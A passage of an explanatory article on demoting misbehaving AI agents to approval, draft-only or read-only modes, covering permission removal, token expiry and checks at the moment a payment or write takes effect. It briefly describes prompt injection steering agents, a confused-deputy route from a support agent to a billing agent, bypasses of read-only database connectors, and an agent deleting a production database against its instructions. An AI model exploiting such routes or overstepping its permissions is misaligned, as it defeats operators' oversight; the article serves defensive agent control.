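# Demoting an AI agent to read-only or draft-only mode instead of shutting it down

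## What does it mean to demote an agent instead of shutting it down?

Demoting an AI agent means removing some of its permissions while it keeps running. An operator might stop a customer-support agent from issuing refunds but let it keep answering customers' questions. A full shutdown stops the agent entirely. Operators face this choice when an agent in production (live use with real customers and records) makes mistakes, follows instructions planted by an outsider, or meets conditions it wasn't tested for.

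TechTarget, a business technology trade publication, describes the usual form of full shutdown as a "hard stop", which cuts the agent's network connections, ends its processes and revokes its access keys. Demotion appeals to operators because a hard stop can itself cause problems. Arthur, a firm that sells agent controls, ranks taking an agent offline as the most disruptive option in its *Best Practices for Building Agents Recap*.

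### Agents, tools and permissions

An agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it look things up and act in other systems. A tool is one operation the agent can call, such as reading an order, updating a record or issuing a refund. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, the software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model. *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle, which repeats until the model produces a final answer without a tool request. A permission is a rule about which tools the agent may call, on which records, and up to what limit.

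*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's "agency" from its "autonomy". Agency is the agent's capacity to carry out actions, which depends heavily on its tools. Autonomy is how far its designers let it work without a user's involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background unwatched. An agent with many tools that stops to ask for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The paper also treats autonomy as a developer's choice, separate from the model's capability. An operator can therefore demote an agent without altering the model.

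Some commercial products already separate the two properties. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a documentation page for an agent that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, distinguishes the agent's run mode (whether it must ask before acting) from its permissions (whether it can reach the resource). The agent acts only if both allow the action.

### The ladder of modes

It helps to picture an agent's possible configurations as steps on a ladder.

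Full autonomy is the highest level and the normal configuration, in which the agent acts within its limits without needing approval for each action. In approval mode, the next level down, the agent still carries out actions itself, but only after a person approves each one. In draft-only mode, it answers questions and prepares messages or changes, which a person reviews and carries out. In read-only mode, it can look up information and answer questions, but it cannot change anything, send anything or make payments. Full shutdown is the lowest level. The three modes between full autonomy and shutdown are called the degraded modes.

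A reply to the customer inside a conversation the customer opened counts as answering, while an email to someone else or a notice to a supplier counts as sending.

In both approval mode and draft-only mode, a person reviews the agent's proposed action and decides whether it should go ahead. The agent then carries out the action in approval mode, while the person does so in draft-only mode. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that finds a web application running slowly and proposes to restart it, with one button to approve and one to deny. If the engineer approves, the agent restarts the application with its own permissions. In draft-only mode, the agent would write up the same proposal, and the engineer would open the control panel and restart the application. Unlike a draft-only agent, an agent in approval mode still has the power to act, so a fault in the approval step could let an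 unapproved action through.

Draft-only mode is also not strictly read-only. When an agent saves an unsent email in the company's mail system or places a proposed refund in a queue for staff, it writes a small record to a business system. If its credentials permit only reading, these drafts will fail to save. *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, an article from a firm that sells access control, makes the same distinction for software repositories. It would let agents inspect code broadly but require a medium level of trust to open a draft change, even though the draft alters nothing in production. An agent can stay strictly read-only if it shows its draft on screen and a person copies it across.

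The steps down the ladder reduce two properties that Feng and colleagues distinguish, autonomy and agency. Moving from full autonomy to approval mode lowers the agent's autonomy but leaves its tools in place. Moving to draft-only or read-only mode lowers its agency by taking tools away. A read-only agent may still answer hundreds of customers an hour without anyone checking its answers, so by their definitions it has low agency and high autonomy. "Read-only" describes the agent's access and doesn't imply that anyone is supervising it.

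### What a customer gets in each mode

In an invented example, a customer-support agent receives 1,000 requests an hour. Of these, 600 are questions, 300 need a change to a record (such as a new delivery address) and 100 need a refund.

| Mode | 600 questions | 300 record changes | 100 refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | The agent answers at once | The agent makes the change at once | The agent pays at once, within its limits |
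| Approval mode | The agent answers at once | The agent makes the change after a staff member approves | The agent pays after a staff member approves |
| Draft-only mode | The agent answers at once | The agent prepares the change and a staff member makes it | The agent prepares the refund and a staff member pays it |
| Read-only mode | The agent answers at once | The agent explains how to get the change made | The agent explains the refund rules |
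| Full shutdown | The agent gives no answer | The agent changes nothing | The agent pays nothing |

The 600 customers with questions notice no change until the full shutdown in the bottom row. For the other 400, approval mode and draft-only mode feel much the same, because they get what they asked for but have to wait for a member of staff. Their service gets much worse in read-only mode. The agent can tell a customer that the parcel went to the old address, but it cannot correct the address or even open a ticket asking a colleague to do so, because opening a ticket is also a write. It can only say whom to contact. After a full shutdown, all 1,000 customers depend on whatever else the company offers, such as a telephone line.

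An operator can give an agent different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Microsoft's customers set the run mode for each trigger or scheduled task, and a global setting caps them all. The support agent could likewise keep full autonomy for address changes and drop to draft-only mode for refunds. TechTarget considers a support agent that issues refunds outside the company's policy, and suggests that a kill switch might disable the agent, revoke its access to tools and halt its current sessions. In the invented example, that response would stop 900 requests an hour that have nothing to do with refunds. Removing only the refund tool would let those requests continue, provided the fault is confined to refunds.

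A single ladder of modes is a simplification once modes vary by task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) defines the ordering more exactly. One state of authority *A* is at or below another state *B* only if *A* is no more permissive than *B* in any respect, so *B* allows every request that *A* allows. Many pairs of states can't be ranked this way. Suppose one configuration lets the support agent change records but not pay refunds, and another lets it pay refunds but not change records. Neither is below the other, and switching between them removes one power and adds another. Shajari calls this a lateral reconfiguration. An operator who makes such a switch during an incident has not demoted the agent, even if the new setting sounds more cautious.

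Shajari also argues that an agent can lose authority without having done anything wrong. His example is a trading agent that a firm tested under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. If a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the firm no longer has evidence that the agent is safe to run alone, even though its model, strategy and credentials are unchanged. The firm might then lower the agent's position limits, require human approval of its trades or restrict it to recommendations. Shajari has tested the scheme only against a simulated broker, so his work is more useful for defining demotion than for judging how well it works.

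### Gartner's levels and its forecast

The best-known version of the ladder comes from Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to technology managers. In May 2026 Gartner (2026) sorted agents into four levels:

1. Observe: the agent has read-only access to defined data sources, and only the user who asked sees its output.
2. Advise: the agent produces recommendations, drafts or proposed actions, and people review all of its output and carry out the actions by hand.
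3. Act with approval: the agent can write data, send communications or modify configurations, but only after a person explicitly approves every action.
4. Act autonomously: the agent acts within set limits, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results.

These correspond closely to read-only mode, draft-only mode, approval mode and full autonomy, with two differences at the Advise level. Gartner has people review everything an Advise agent produces, whereas a support agent in draft-only mode still answers questions directly. And Gartner gives Advise agents "no write access to any system" while listing email drafting among their common uses. Both can be true only if the drafts stay out of the mail system until a person puts them there. (Gartner also warns of automation bias at this level, the tendency of people to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.)

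Gartner offers the levels as a way to match controls to agents. Its analyst Shiva Varma says companies treat the governance of agents as "binary, either locked down or fully trusted", which leads them to restrict simple agents too much and autonomous agents too little. Demotion adds a second use for the levels, since an operator can move a single agent between them while it runs.

In the announcement, Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in production. Because the forecast combines demotion with removal, even if it came true it would not show whether companies had mostly kept their agents on reduced permissions or mostly got rid of them. Gartner also doesn't explain how it reached the figure, or whether the 40% refers to all enterprises or only to those that run autonomous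 agents.

The base matters because such agents were rare not long before. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees. Only 15% said they were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents. The survey counted managers rather than companies, and adoption may have grown a good deal since. Still, a company can only demote an agent it has deployed, so the forecast for 2027 depends on either rapid adoption or a narrower group of companies than "enterprises" suggests.

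In a separate forecast with nearly the same number, Gartner (2025) predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. That forecast concerns projects, many of them experiments that never reached a customer, and is unrelated to demotion.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have long built machines that lose some function instead of failing outright, a property they call graceful degradation. Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962) gave an early description of it, without using the name, in *D825*, a paper on a military computer that the Burroughs company built from interchangeable modules. They argued that a single computer was unacceptable for military command because the failure of any part disabled the whole. If a module failed in the D825, the rest kept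 working as a smaller system, "perhaps at a reduced rate".

Later work made the idea more precise. Parhami, in *From Defects to Failures*, distinguishes seven states of a computer system, from ideal to failed, with "degraded" just above "failed". A degraded system fails when its results are untrustworthy or late. By that standard, a demoted agent that keeps giving customers wrong answers has failed, however few permissions it has left. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed using a set of specifications, ordered from strict to loose, to write down in advance what a program still guarantees as conditions worsen. Each specification is tied to the constraints the system can still meet.

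Demotion differs from this tradition in which functions it removes. *Using Architectural Properties to Model System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) describes systems that shed non-critical features and preserve critical ones. An operator who demotes an agent does nearly the reverse, removing the most consequential powers (payments, changes to records) and keeping the least consequential. This is because a misbehaving agent, unlike a failed module, can still do its job, such as issuing refunds, but the operator no longer trusts it to issue the right ones.

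Grading how much a machine does for itself has a separate history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles, through later work on human factors, to the car industry's levels of driving automation.

*Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) proposed a pattern for AI software called an "AI mode switcher", which lets users turn the AI part of a system on or off as needed, and classed the kill switch as a special type of mode switcher. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) developed the pattern, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes it for software architects in *AI Mode Switcher*. The system can carry out the AI's decisions automatically, or a human expert can approve or override them first. A fallback can also restore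 the state from before a decision took effect.

The pattern thus includes something like approval mode but no graded permissions between on and off. CSIRO's examples help explain why. In Tesla's driver assistance, Waymo's cars with safety drivers and a Baidu minibus with a staff member on board, a person in the vehicle can take over the whole task at once. A company whose agent handles 1,000 requests an hour seldom has someone ready to do that. CSIRO lists as a drawback that performance depends heavily on the quality of the non-AI parts.

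Designs from 2026 add intermediate steps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines an operation called "Narrow", which lets an agent continue from where it is with only some of its former capabilities. In the paper's example the restriction lasts for a single tool call, whereas a demotion after an incident would last until somebody reversed it. Lin and colleagues object, much as Gartner does, that existing defences can only allow or block an action. Their harness sorts tools into five tiers of risk. When it detects an attack, it lowers the highest tier the agent may use, and it raises the limit again after a period of safe behaviour. In their tests, the full system cut the rate of unsafe behaviour by about 38% and the success rate of attacks by about 42% on average, compared with an unprotected agent. Those figures are for four layers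 of defence combined, so we can't tell from them how much the demotion contributed.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) applies the older engineering term to agents and makes the right response depend on the agent's job. A customer-support assistant may give a limited answer, while a safety-critical controller may halt. The paper also requires the software to record that the agent is in a degraded mode, so that nobody mistakes this for normal operation. That mistake would be easy to make with a support agent, because it answers a customer's question just as quickly in read-only mode.

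## How are write, send and payment permissions taken away while the rest keeps working?

An operator can withdraw a permission in three places. The harness can stop offering the tool to the model. A gateway, which is a program that tool calls pass through on their way to other systems, can refuse the call. Or the business system at the far end, such as the order database or the payment provider, can reject the request because the agent's credential no longer covers it. (A credential is the password, key or token with which the agent identifies itself.)

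Having the business system refuse the action is the most reliable method, because it works whatever the model writes and whatever faults the harness has. Removing the tool from the harness is usually quicker and makes the model less likely to promise a customer a refund it can't issue, so an operator will normally want to do both.

Telling the agent to stop issuing refunds is not enough, because the instruction leaves all its permissions in place. ITWeb's opinion article *Every agent is a database user* cites a case from April 2026 in which an agent deleted a production database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was able to do this because its access token allowed it, even though its instructions prohibited it.

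### Listing and classifying the tools

The operator starts with a list of everything the agent can do. Suppose the support agent has the nine tools below. The right-hand columns show what the operator decides for each tool in two of the degraded modes.

| Tool | Effect | Read-only mode | Draft-only mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Reads a record | Keep | Keep |
| Search the help pages | Reads public text | Keep | Keep |
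| Check an address | Queries an outside firm, which charges for each check | Remove | Remove |
| Manage a subscription | Shows, changes or cancels it, depending on the request | Allow "show" only | Allow "show" only |
| Save a draft | Writes to a queue that staff review | Remove | Keep |
| Open a ticket | Writes a record and emails the customer | Remove | Remove |
| Change an order | Writes to a record | Remove | Remove |
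| Send an email | Sends a message outside the conversation | Remove | Remove |
| Issue a refund | Pays money | Remove | Remove |

An agent can have permissions that don't appear in the harness's list of tools. Its database login may be able to delete orders even though no tool is meant for that, and a general-purpose tool that runs database queries would let the model delete them. The agent may also share its login with other software. Oleria (2026), a firm that sells identity controls, says that many agents share one service account with dozens of others. If the support agent uses the same login as the company's online checkout, removing that login's write access will stop the checkout too.

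The remedy is to give each agent its own identity before anything goes wrong. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends that this identity be separate from that of the person who launched the agent and have permissions specific to the agent's task.

Most of the tools in the table are easy to classify. *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling* sorts the operations of technical agents into four tiers: inspecting; diagnosing and testing; opening tickets and drafting changes; and modifying, deploying or deleting. Diagnosis and testing have their own tier because a test can use up resources or expose sensitive information even when it changes nothing. The article groups tickets with drafts, which makes sense for an internal engineering ticket, but the support agent's ticket tool emails the customer, so it belongs with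 the tools that send.

The address check looks like a read, and a programmer might well name it "get_address_status", but every call costs money. Other lookups have effects that aren't obvious from their names. Opening a link from an email can confirm an order or cancel a subscription, and viewing a shared document may notify its owner. To find these effects, someone has to check what the receiving system does with the request.

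The subscription tool doesn't fit into a single class, because its effect depends on the arguments the model supplies. An operator can split it into separate tools or have the gateway inspect each call and pass only requests to show a subscription. A tool server, a program that offers a set of tools to agents, presents the same problem because it may include both harmless lookups and changes to people's access rights. The article therefore recommends classifying each operation, and its sample policy denies anything that no rule allows. Under such a policy, a tool that the operator forgot to classify stops working during a demotion, which is safer than leaving it on unnoticed.

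Labels supplied with tools help only a little. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's author add a hint that the tool is read-only, but the protocol doesn't prevent that tool from writing. An operator can use the hints to sort a long list of tools for inspection, but shouldn't grant access based on them.

Automatic enforcement depends on the labels too. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that labels every agent, tool and database with security attributes and tracks how information flows between them. Its policies then allow an action, ask the user or block it. In the paper's tests, none of the benchmark attacks succeeded. But the paper assumes that the tools come from a trusted supplier, so the result doesn't show what happens when a tool's label is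 wrong.

Their work also identifies a gap that an operator can't find by listing an agent's tools. In a system of several agents, one can message another and ask it to act. Security engineers call the second agent a "confused deputy" if it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose the support agent loses its refund tool but can still message a billing agent that has one. A customer could then plant an instruction that gets the support agent to request a refund from the billing agent. The operator has to treat messaging other agents as a tool and classify it by what the recipients can do.

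### Record changes

For a database, the firmest control is the role, the account the agent logs in with. The database checks the role's privileges on every attempt to read or change data. If the role can read certain tables but can't insert, update or delete, the database rejects any change, however the model words the request.

To make the switch, the operator can either revoke the write privileges of the agent's existing role or prepare a read-only role in advance and have the harness log in with that instead. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a revocation applies to the next statement, even on a connection that is already open. Connections opened under the old role keep its privileges after a change of role, so the operator must also close those connections.

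Many tool servers have their own read-only setting, which looks simpler than restricting the database role but is much weaker. The server rejects queries that would change data, while the role may keep its full powers. In 2026, a flaw was disclosed in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) connector that links agents to PostgreSQL databases. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the connector permits only reads unless whoever starts it chooses otherwise. It enforced this with a list of forbidden operations, but AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), a security bulletin of 4 September, disclosed that the list was incomplete. An outsider without a login could change data through a connector set to read-only by placing specially written text in material that a legitimate user's session submitted.

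Five days later AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed a worse flaw in the same check. On some databases that customers ran themselves, an outsider could use the connector in its default read-only mode to run commands on the computer that hosted the database. This worked only if the agent's role was an administrator or had the privilege to launch programs, which is far more power than reading requires.

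Version 1.1.7 of the connector fixed both flaws. HOL dates that version to 25 June, about ten weeks before the first bulletin, so operators who update promptly already had the fix when AWS announced the problem. AWS also recommends a dedicated role that can only connect and read, and describes the connector's list as a second layer. If a query gets past the list, the role still limits what it can do. This advice applies well beyond this product.

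Datadog Security Labs describes a similar weakness in an earlier PostgreSQL tool server, which wrapped each query in a read-only transaction so that the database would refuse changes. But the server accepted several statements at once, and one of them could end the transaction so that the rest ran outside it. *MCP Servers for SQL*, a guide from the vendor Draxlr, reports that the independent researcher Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 database tool servers in 2026. The guide doesn't give the number he examined, so the failure rate is unknown, but 14 cases are enough to make a server's read-only switch a poor sole defence during an incident.

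A database role with only read permission on tables may still be able to change data. Some stored functions run with their owner's privileges, and a query that appears only to read can call one that writes. To make the role strictly read-only, an operator also has to remove its access to those functions.

### Email

Draft-only mode works best if the mail service has separate permissions for drafting and sending, and the two largest business services differ on this.

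Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software accesses Microsoft 365, has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. Mail.ReadWrite lets an application create and edit messages, but sending them requires Mail.Send. If the operator withdraws Mail.Send, the agent can still save drafts, but the mail service rejects any attempt to send them.

Gmail has a send-only permission but no draft-only one. The narrowest general permission that lets an application save drafts, gmail.compose, also lets it send them, so only the harness or the gateway can stop an agent with that permission from sending. For a firmer barrier, the operator can reduce the agent to Gmail's read-only permission and have it save drafts elsewhere, such as in the queue of the company's support software. Staff then have to copy each draft into an email themselves, which takes some time.

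Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission also covers deleting messages, so a "draft-only" agent with that permission could erase a customer's complaint. If the operator is demoting the agent because of prompt injection, keeping drafts out of the mailbox would be safer there as well.

Mail permissions also don't cover every message that leaves the company. In the table, opening a ticket emails the customer, and the ticket system sends that email with its own credential. Many order systems do the same when a delivery date changes. Withdrawing the agent's mail permission doesn't stop these messages, which end only when the agent loses the tool that triggers them.

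### Payments

Payment providers commonly identify a merchant's software by a secret key. A full key lets the software do nearly everything the merchant can, including issuing refunds. Some providers also offer restricted keys. Stripe, for example, lets a merchant choose no access, read access or write access for each type of record. With read-only access to refunds, the support agent can still tell a customer whether a refund has gone through. The operator should create the restricted key in advance, replace the full key with it during the demotion, and then cancel the full key if the agent ever had direct access to it. Cancelling the full key will break any other software that uses it.

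A spending limit of zero has a similar effect, provided that the payment provider or the gateway enforces it. The agent can still exceed a limit that is written only in its instructions. The operator should test the setting, because some software treats zero as "no limit".

An agent that has lost its refund tool may try to satisfy an angry customer with store credit, a discount code or a free replacement parcel, all of which also cost the company money. These often run through the order system, where neither the restricted key nor the payment limit applies. It therefore makes sense to classify tools by whether they transfer anything of value, and to withdraw all the ones that do at the same time.

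### The delay before a withdrawal takes effect

Changing an agent's permissions in an administrator's console doesn't always take effect immediately. Many systems give software an access token, a temporary pass that records who holds it, which system it is for and what it permits. The receiving system may accept the token until it expires, without checking with the issuer for changes.

According to Microsoft's documentation on agent identities, Entra, the company's service for managing logins and access, checks its access policies each time an agent requests a token. This typically happens when the old token expires or when a critical event forces a new check. Entra's access tokens usually last 60 to 90 minutes. The invented support agent receives 100 refund requests an hour, so with a fresh 90-minute token it could pay up to 150 more refunds after the operator removed its permission, if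 nothing else stopped it.

An agent also typically needs a separate token for each system it uses, and these tokens expire at different times. For a while, the agent might still be able to send email after it can no longer change orders. If an operator sees one refusal and concludes that the demotion is complete, the agent could still have other permissions for another hour.

Revoking a token before it expires works only if the identity service and the receiving system both support it. In Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation, the identity service notifies the receiving system of a critical event, and that system then rejects the token. The standard critical events tend to concern a whole account, such as an administrator disabling it. Removing one permission may not count, so early revocation suits a full shutdown better than a demotion. Blocking the agent from getting new tokens isn't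 enough either, because it can still use the ones it has.

A gateway can shorten the gap by refusing refund calls at once, whatever the agent's token permits, as long as the agent has no route around it. Shorter token lifetimes also reduce the delay but require more frequent renewals. Sherlock recommends credentials that expire after a set time so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Microsoft (2026) announced a preview in December that lets administrators grant application roles, which are named sets of powers within an application, for a limited period instead of permanently. An agent with a time-limited role loses its power to act unless somebody renews the role, which helps if the operator is slow to notice a fault.

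### Checking that the demotion worked

The operator then has to confirm that the write, send and payment tools fail and the reading tools still work. For the support agent, this means trying to change the address on a test order, email a test account and refund a small test payment. At least one attempt should use a session that began before the change, since an old token or open database connection could still work there. The business system itself should reject the attempts. If only the harness blocks them, the credential may still have all its former permissions.

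The reading tools need their own test because some of them also write data. For instance, a lookup tool may record each search in an audit table, so it will fail once the database role loses write permission. The operator can restore permission to add rows to that table only.

As the AWS case shows, these tests confirm only that the normal route is closed. An ordinary attempt to update a record through the flawed connector would have failed, and the operator would have recorded a successful demotion. To rule out abnormal routes, the operator also has to inspect the privileges of the role itself.

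Monitoring the agent after demotion is also useful. Sherlock lists repeated permission denials among the signs of unusual behaviour that a gateway can detect, but a demoted agent may produce many of them simply because the harness still offers it tools that no longer work. Removing those tools from its menu reduces these harmless denials, making a real attack easier to spot in the log.

### Products that narrow a running agent's permissions

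Vendors now sell systems that carry out some of these steps automatically. Microsoft's are the closest to demotion as defined here. The company announced them on 19 October 2026, when Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, introduced new capabilities to contain the risk from agents. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes three parts that work together:

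- Dynamic Permissions gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, for as long as the task lasts, and never more than its user has.
- Dynamic Agent Risk continuously estimates how risky the agent has become, using signals such as its configuration, the resources it can reach and whether its actions are drifting from what the user intended.
- Dynamic Conditional Access uses changes in that estimate to impose restrictions. It can block writes while preserving reads, narrow the data the agent can reach, require human approval or, at the highest levels of risk, stop the agent.

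Microsoft uses a hypothetical agent that processes expense claims to illustrate what it says the system can do. If the agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its task, the system could remove its permission to approve expenses but still let it review them. The software would move the agent from full autonomy to a read-only or draft-only mode without waiting for an operator.

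Microsoft first released Dynamic Permissions to customers as a preview. On 17 November, Bradley (2026) wrote in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* that it included access controls for agents, a configurable catalogue, detections and separation-of-duties rules. These rules prevent one account from holding two powers that should check each other, such as requesting and approving a payment. They could be useful in a demotion because they would limit the damage if an operator restored permissions piecemeal.

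In June, Microsoft (2026) also introduced Execution Containers for Windows, to limit what an agent can access and do on the computer where it runs. Clubic's French report, *Pour limiter les dérapages, Microsoft veut surveiller les agents IA en continu*, says that Microsoft announced their general availability in early October and that they apply a firm's rules to the agent's files, applications and network connections. Such a container suits an agent that edits files on a laptop. It would do less for the support agent, whose order lookups and order changes probably go to the same server over the same connection.

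Other firms put the control in a gateway. Help Net Security's *Linx Security extends identity governance to AI agent actions* (2026) reports the company's claim that its product allows or blocks every tool call based on who is behind the agent, how risky the call is and what the agent is trying to do. The product can also make these decisions for a gateway that the customer already runs. Oleria says its gateway can also send an action to a person for approval, so an operator could require approval for refunds but not for lookups.

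Both products can control only the calls that pass through the gateway. If a developer once gave the support agent a direct database login, the agent can use it to bypass the gateway. Oleria addresses this by having the gateway hold the credentials and make the calls. This would also remove most of the delay from old tokens, since the agent would have none to reuse. But the agent could still bypass the gateway with any existing credential missing from the operator's list.

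## What happens to a task already under way when permissions change?

When an operator demotes an agent, some of its tasks are usually half finished. Withdrawing a tool stops the agent from making new calls with it, but a call it has already made may still be waiting in a queue with a staff member's approval. These pending calls need separate handling.

### One refund during a demotion

Suppose the support agent runs in approval mode for refunds, and the operator demotes it to read-only mode after finding that it has proposed refunds outside company policy. The times and amounts below are invented.

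1. 14:02:00: A customer asks for $80 back for a broken lamp. The agent looks up the order and requests the refund.
2. 14:04:00: A staff member approves the request.
3. 14:04:01: The harness confirms that the agent may issue refunds and puts the payment in a queue.
4. 14:04:05: The operator demotes the agent.
5. 14:04:09: The payment reaches the front of the queue, and the queue software sends it to the payment provider.

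If no system checks the agent's permission after 14:04:01, the provider pays the refund even though the agent lost its permission to issue refunds four seconds earlier. Removing the refund tool from the harness's menu doesn't stop the payment, because the model has already called the tool. Replacing the agent's payment key helps only if the queue uses that key. If the queue has its own credential, the provider receives what looks like an ordinary request from the company. Some system has to check the agent's current permission at 14:04:09 to stop the refund.

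The company may well want to pay this customer, since the lamp is broken and a person approved the refund. But without that late check, whether the customer gets paid depends on the length of the queue.

### Checking permission at the moment of effect

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). The vendors have since fixed all of the faults. In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval never covered. In the other five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it.

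In one of those five, which closely resembles the refund, OpenClaw ran a queued action even though its policy had become stricter after the action was queued. With the fix, OpenClaw checks the policy again when its gateway delivers the action to the machine that will run it, which still leaves a short gap before the action runs. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the advisories don't show how common the problem is across products.

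The same gap exists in toolkits that developers use to build agents. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval features of LangChain and OpenHands run an approved call without rechecking the approval or the state of outside systems. In one test, he changed the facts behind an approval after the model had requested a write and before LangChain carried it out. LangChain still made all 28 affected writes. When he added a check before the tool ran and another inside the receiving service, his software refused all 28. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so warning it could not have prevented the error.

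An extra check shortly before the write narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In a scripted comparison, Santos-Grueiro tested several defences on 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised writes. Rechecking the record before writing stopped only three of the unauthorised writes and missed every case in which something changed after the recheck. When the service made the check and the write in one indivisible step, it stopped all 12 unauthorised writes and allowed all 12 authorised ones. A database can do this by locking the permission while it makes the change, so that a demotion takes effect either before the write or after it.

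He calls the requirement commit-time authorization. For the $80 refund, it would mean that the following are all true when the money moves:

- Nobody has withdrawn the approval.
- The facts behind it, such as the state of the order, haven't changed.
- Any earlier step it depends on, such as the lamp's return, is complete.
- The payment matches what the staff member approved, including the amount and the order.
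- The agent's route to issuing refunds is still open.

A demotion makes the last condition false. All five conditions must also belong to the same approval. Otherwise, software could combine an old approval that is still live with up-to-date facts from a newer one that somebody has withdrawn.

Payments raise a further difficulty because the company holds the permission, an outside provider moves the money, and neither can lock the other's records. For systems with separate owners, Santos-Grueiro uses a reservation, which is a pass that can be used once, for one exact action, and expires after a set time. The approval service issues the reservation, and the receiving service uses it up in the same step as the write. A reservation issued just before a demotion stays valid until it expires, so its lifetime (plus a small allowance for differences between clocks) limits how long after the demotion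 an action can still go through.

That lifetime can be short. In his tests, which used his own services on cloud machines and ran 16 requests at once on different records, over 95% of requests finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. If a payment provider doesn't accept such reservations, the company's gateway could use one up just before calling the provider, leaving only a brief gap between the two steps.

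Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, got a similar result from 112 scripted operations on files, uploads, databases and a local payment ledger. In each, the authority behind the operation had lapsed or changed after the software approved a plan. Software that relied on the earlier approval rejected none of the operations, while a version that checked the current authority before each one rejected all 112. The second version also let the work through in all 16 cases where the authority was still valid. The tests ran on local systems, so they don't cover delays in spreading a revocation across a large company's servers.

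### Letting work finish, cutting it off or reversing it

Checking permissions when an action takes effect gives the operator control over actions already under way, but the operator still has to decide what should happen to them.

Letting started work finish causes the least disruption, and the money at risk is fairly easy to estimate. With 100 refund requests an hour and about two minutes from request to payment, three or four refunds are in progress at any moment. If they average $80, the company risks around $300 by letting them through. That may be acceptable if the operator is demoting the agent for an unrelated fault, such as errors in address changes. It's a poor choice after a prompt injection, because the refunds in progress may be the ones the attacker wanted, and the staff member may have approved them based on a misleading summary. An operator who lets work finish should let through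 only the approved payments, rather than leave the refund tool on for a few minutes while the agent finishes.

Cutting work off protects the money better, but it can leave a task half done. Suppose the agent marks the order as refunded, then pays, then emails the customer. If it is demoted after marking the order but before paying, the company's records show a refund that the customer never received. A colleague who looks up the order would then wrongly tell the customer that the money is on its way. *Resilient Write* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit in the software it presents for protecting an agent's file changes. The software writes each file completely or not at all, but if an agent crashes after writing two of three files, the software can't restore the original set.

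Transaction software, which holds back a group of steps until all of them are ready, can prevent some of these half-finished tasks, but it doesn't replace the permission check. When Santos-Grueiro tested one such system, Atomix, it released ten publications whose prerequisites were complete, even though six no longer had a valid approval. After Santos-Grueiro added an approval check to the final write, the system released the four authorised publications and refused the other six.

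Interrupting a task is hardest to manage when the harness has sent a refund request to the payment provider and hasn't received a reply, because the provider may or may not have paid. Sending the request again could pay the customer twice, unless both requests carry the same idempotency key, a label the provider uses to recognise repeats. Looking up the refund is safer, and an agent in read-only mode can still do that.

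Reversing completed steps works well for records if the company has kept the old values and nobody has changed the record since. But a company can't unsend an email, and it usually has to ask for a refund back once the money has reached the customer's card. *Kill Switch (AI)*, a glossary entry from PointGuard AI, which sells agent controls, lists rollback only "where possible". Undoing a change is also a write, so a demoted agent can't do it, and a person or a separate program has to.

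Most demotions will need a mixture of approaches. The operator can hold payments that are still in the queue and check the status of those that were sent but got no reply. Completed steps can stand unless the fault affected them or they leave a record that is now false, like the order marked as refunded.

Some approvals can survive a demotion. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proposes software that records which facts and permissions each approval depends on. When one of these changes, the software cancels only the approvals that depend on it. In the paper's example, a user booking flights for two passengers changes one passenger's travel date, and the other passenger's booking stays approved. If the new fare is above the user's limit, the software asks only about that limit. Users can raise limits they set themselves, but they can't override the business's rules.

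By this logic, a customer's confirmation of a new delivery address would still hold after the agent lost its refund tool, but the customer's agreement could not restore the tool. The method improved both safety and task completion with three models on simulated airline and retail tasks. Coarser rules can block legitimate writes, as in one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, where approval covered a whole record and a change to a field that nobody had read was enough to stop the write.

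### Do agents notice that their authority has changed?

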